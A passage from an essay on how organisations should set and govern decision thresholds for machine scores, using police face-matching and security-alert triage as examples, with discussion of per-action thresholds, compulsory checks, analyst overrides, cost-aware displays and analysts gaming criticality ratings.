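Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that the scientist can report a hypothesis's probability and leave the choice to others, so she doesn't have to accept or reject it. Different people may use the same hypothesis for different decisions, and she can't know what is at stake in all of them.

Jeffrey's advice suits the modeller who builds the face-matching program. She doesn't know whether a client will use a match to request a passenger list or to make an arrest, so she should supply calibrated scores and the error rates at several thresholds. But Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting that it is the right figure. If the modeller reports 0.72, she has to decide how much testing is enough to support it. A test on sharp photographs and a small file may be good enough for sorting holiday pictures but not for policing. If she also supplies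 a default threshold, she chooses the threshold for every client who doesn't change it.

Ruth can only partly follow Jeffrey. She could write that the man at the terminal is probably the dealer, give the probability and let the reader decide what to do. But she has to leave out some weak matches, and the reader can't apply a threshold to those. Some of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted also wanted reports that need no interpretation, and an analyst makes more of the reader's decisions as she simplifies her findings.

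This suggests that the modeller should be responsible for what a score means and which images that meaning holds for, and the analyst for the evidence she adds. The manager should decide how serious each kind of error is, because he answers for the unit's mistakes and has to apply the same values to everyone. Individual analysts shouldn't be able to change that decision to suit a case.

But a manager may undervalue harm to people outside the organisation, such as those in the custody photographs. Someone independent should be able to see and challenge the weight given to each harm. The British Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a body that could monitor police use of biometrics and enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish their thresholds and justify any change.

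### Where a single threshold works

A single fixed threshold works best when staff take the same action every time, on similar material, with little to go on except the score. Scanning crowds for wanted people comes close, because an officer in the street has little time to weigh other evidence before approaching someone. At a threshold of 0.6, London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, according to POST. A fixed threshold can therefore produce few false alarms, but the figures don't include wanted people the system missed, so they can't establish that 0.6 was the best setting.

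Letting analysts set the threshold makes sense when a case is too unusual for a rule written in advance, or when the analyst has a good record on similar decisions. Most units fall between those suited to a fixed threshold and those suited to analyst discretion, and would do better with a mix of the two.

### Thresholds for each action and level of stakes

The unit could list its common actions and set a threshold for each, with separate levels for matches of high and low criticality. Using the costs from the earlier examples, its rule would look like this:

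| Action | High criticality | Low criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Request a passenger list | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| State the match in a report | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The rule does not depend on who is on duty, so it treats similar cases the same way, and an auditor can check it. It should apply to the probability after analysts have added their evidence. If they have none to add, they can use a calibrated score directly.

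Most of the benefit here comes from separating the actions. As shown above, a single threshold of 0.5 nearly triples the loss on highly critical matches. Using 0.10 and 0.90 for all matches would add nothing to the loss on the highly critical ones and only 12% to the loss on the others. Using 0.25 and 0.75 throughout would be worse, adding 25% to the loss on the highly critical matches. These percentages depend on invented costs and evenly spread scores. Where stakes vary more within one action, as with Elkan's card payments of $10 and $1,000, setting separate thresholds for different stakes helps much more.

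A unit should therefore start with one threshold per action. It should add levels of criticality only if the consequences differ widely and someone can judge criticality reliably.

### Compulsory checks

A unit can also require a check before anyone acts on a match whose score falls within the checking range calculated earlier. This is the best design when both kinds of error are serious and an easy, independent check exists. The British police rules go further by requiring a visual review and other evidence before officers act on any match.

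Biometric Update reports that, in practice, investigators sometimes acted on a match without corroborating it. HMICFRS's own press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, adds that some forces have established policies while others rely on limited national guidance. A compulsory check needs a control to enforce it, such as a case system that blocks an officer from recording an arrest until someone has entered the corroborating evidence.

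Looking at the photographs again is also a weaker check than it seems. The program has already picked out people who look alike, so its high-scoring false matches are probably the ones officers find hardest to reject. Phone records or a passenger list would be more independent checks.

The Home Office relies on these reviews to stop the software's bias from influencing investigations. The reviews can reduce the harm but still leave some groups at greater risk than others. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women not in the file returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Black men. If officers rejected nine in ten of the false matches in each group, the rates would fall to about 1% for Black women and 0.04% for Black men, but the rate for Black women would still be about 25 times as high.

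### Overrides with recorded reasons

Another design sets a default threshold but lets analysts depart from it if they write down why. It suits units that later learn whether the matches were true and whose analysts often have evidence the program lacks.

The reason should include the new evidence, how far it shifts the odds and whether the program has already used it. The unit could also limit the shift. For example, if the standard is 0.75 and an analyst needs a colleague's agreement to do more than double or halve the odds, she can't enter a match scoring below 0.60 or leave out one scoring 0.86 or more on her own. Ruth's customs note and Karim's knowledge of the brother would both fit within those limits.

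The unit can use its records to test whether the overrides help. If Ruth enters matches that score between 0.60 and 0.75 because her evidence doubles the odds, about 80% of them should turn out to be true. If only about two-thirds are true, as expected from the scores alone, her evidence has added nothing. Twenty overrides would be too few to tell the difference, so the unit would have to collect a couple of hundred, probably from several analysts.

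A strict rule requiring reasons for overrides would block some good ones, because analysts sometimes recognise a pattern they can't describe. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, security analysts gave valid explanations for well under half of their correct decisions. A lax rule would fill the records with phrases like "analyst judgment". The unit could allow a few unexplained overrides, label them and see how they turn out.

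An override can also have effects that the person making it doesn't foresee. Biometric Update notes that British police can lower the threshold for live face scanning without a judge's approval. Computer Weekly reports that false matches increased when the software was tested at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, and that significantly more of them involved Black people than Asian or white people. An officer who lowers the threshold slightly in an emergency may not realise that the extra errors will affect some groups more than others. Tests should establish a minimum threshold that nobody on duty can override.

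### Displays that include the costs

A program could use the score and how bad each kind of error would be to recommend an action, instead of showing the analyst the score alone. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes such a display for security operations centres. It assumes that missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a harmless alert, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09.

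One study compared three rules for escalating alerts, or sending them for further investigation, using two detection models on a public collection of labelled network traffic. The first rule escalates an alert if its raw score is at least 0.5. The second requires a raw score of at least 0.7, to represent analysts who hesitate unless confidence is high. The third, a cost-aware rule, calibrates the scores and then escalates any alert that scores at least 0.09.

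| Model | Rule | Misses | False alarms | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw score, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated score, 0.09 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw score, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
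| Random forest | Calibrated score, 0.09 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with a threshold of 0.5, the cost-aware rule cut the weighted cost to about a sixth for one model and a fifteenth for the other. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated people who follow each rule exactly. They have planned a study with 25 students and 15 practitioners but have not yet run it, so they have not tested whether a display would persuade anyone to change the threshold.

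The comparison also favours their rule, because the same ten-to-one ratio sets its threshold and scores the results. A fairer comparison would be with escalating every alert, which causes no misses and has a cost of one unit per harmless alert, but the study doesn't report that figure. The cost also excludes the fatigue that 50–57% more false alarms might cause. The design includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, those with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55. At a threshold of 0.09, that rule can never change a decision, because all those alerts would be escalated anyway.

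Analysts may ignore a display that only lists costs, as Botzer's students did. A recommendation may have more influence, but whoever enters the costs then effectively sets the threshold. Cost-aware displays are most promising where managers have agreed on the costs, the scores are calibrated and analysts mainly need help with the arithmetic. They are a poor choice where the costs change from case to case and nobody updates them.

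### When analysts rate criticality themselves

A rule with levels of criticality is easy to abuse if the analyst who wants to act also rates how critical the match is. In the unit's table, high criticality lowers the threshold for requesting a passenger list but raises it for a report. An analyst determined to pursue the dealer can call the terminal match critical when she wants the list, then call it a minor detail when she wants it in a report. She can then get the list with a probability of 0.15 and get her statement into the report with 0.80, though an honest and consistent rating would have ruled out one or the other.

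An analyst can also use the rating to avoid work. A busy analyst has a reason to rate every match as minor if critical matches require a second opinion. Putting critical matches at the front of the queue gives all analysts a reason to rate their own as critical, and the queue soon stops being sorted by severity. Analysts may do this without intending to, because one who believes in the conspiracy may sincerely see the match as another sign of it.

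The unit can make abuse harder by having someone else rate each match's importance before seeing its score, and by using that one rating for every action. It can also have the rater check whether deleting the match from the storyline would remove any link between two people, rather than ask how important the match is in general. Deleting the terminal match would remove no link before the unit finds the phone calls, but it would afterwards. The unit should change a rating only when it finds new evidence of that kind.

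Records can also reveal abuse of the ratings. For reports, the rating changes the outcome only for matches with a probability between 0.75 and 0.90. An analyst who rates far more matches as minor in that band than just above or below it may be choosing the rating to get the result she wants. If nobody else has time to rate the matches, the unit should drop the levels and use thresholds of 0.10 for passenger lists and 0.90 for reports. In the example, that costs at most 12% more than a perfect rating would.
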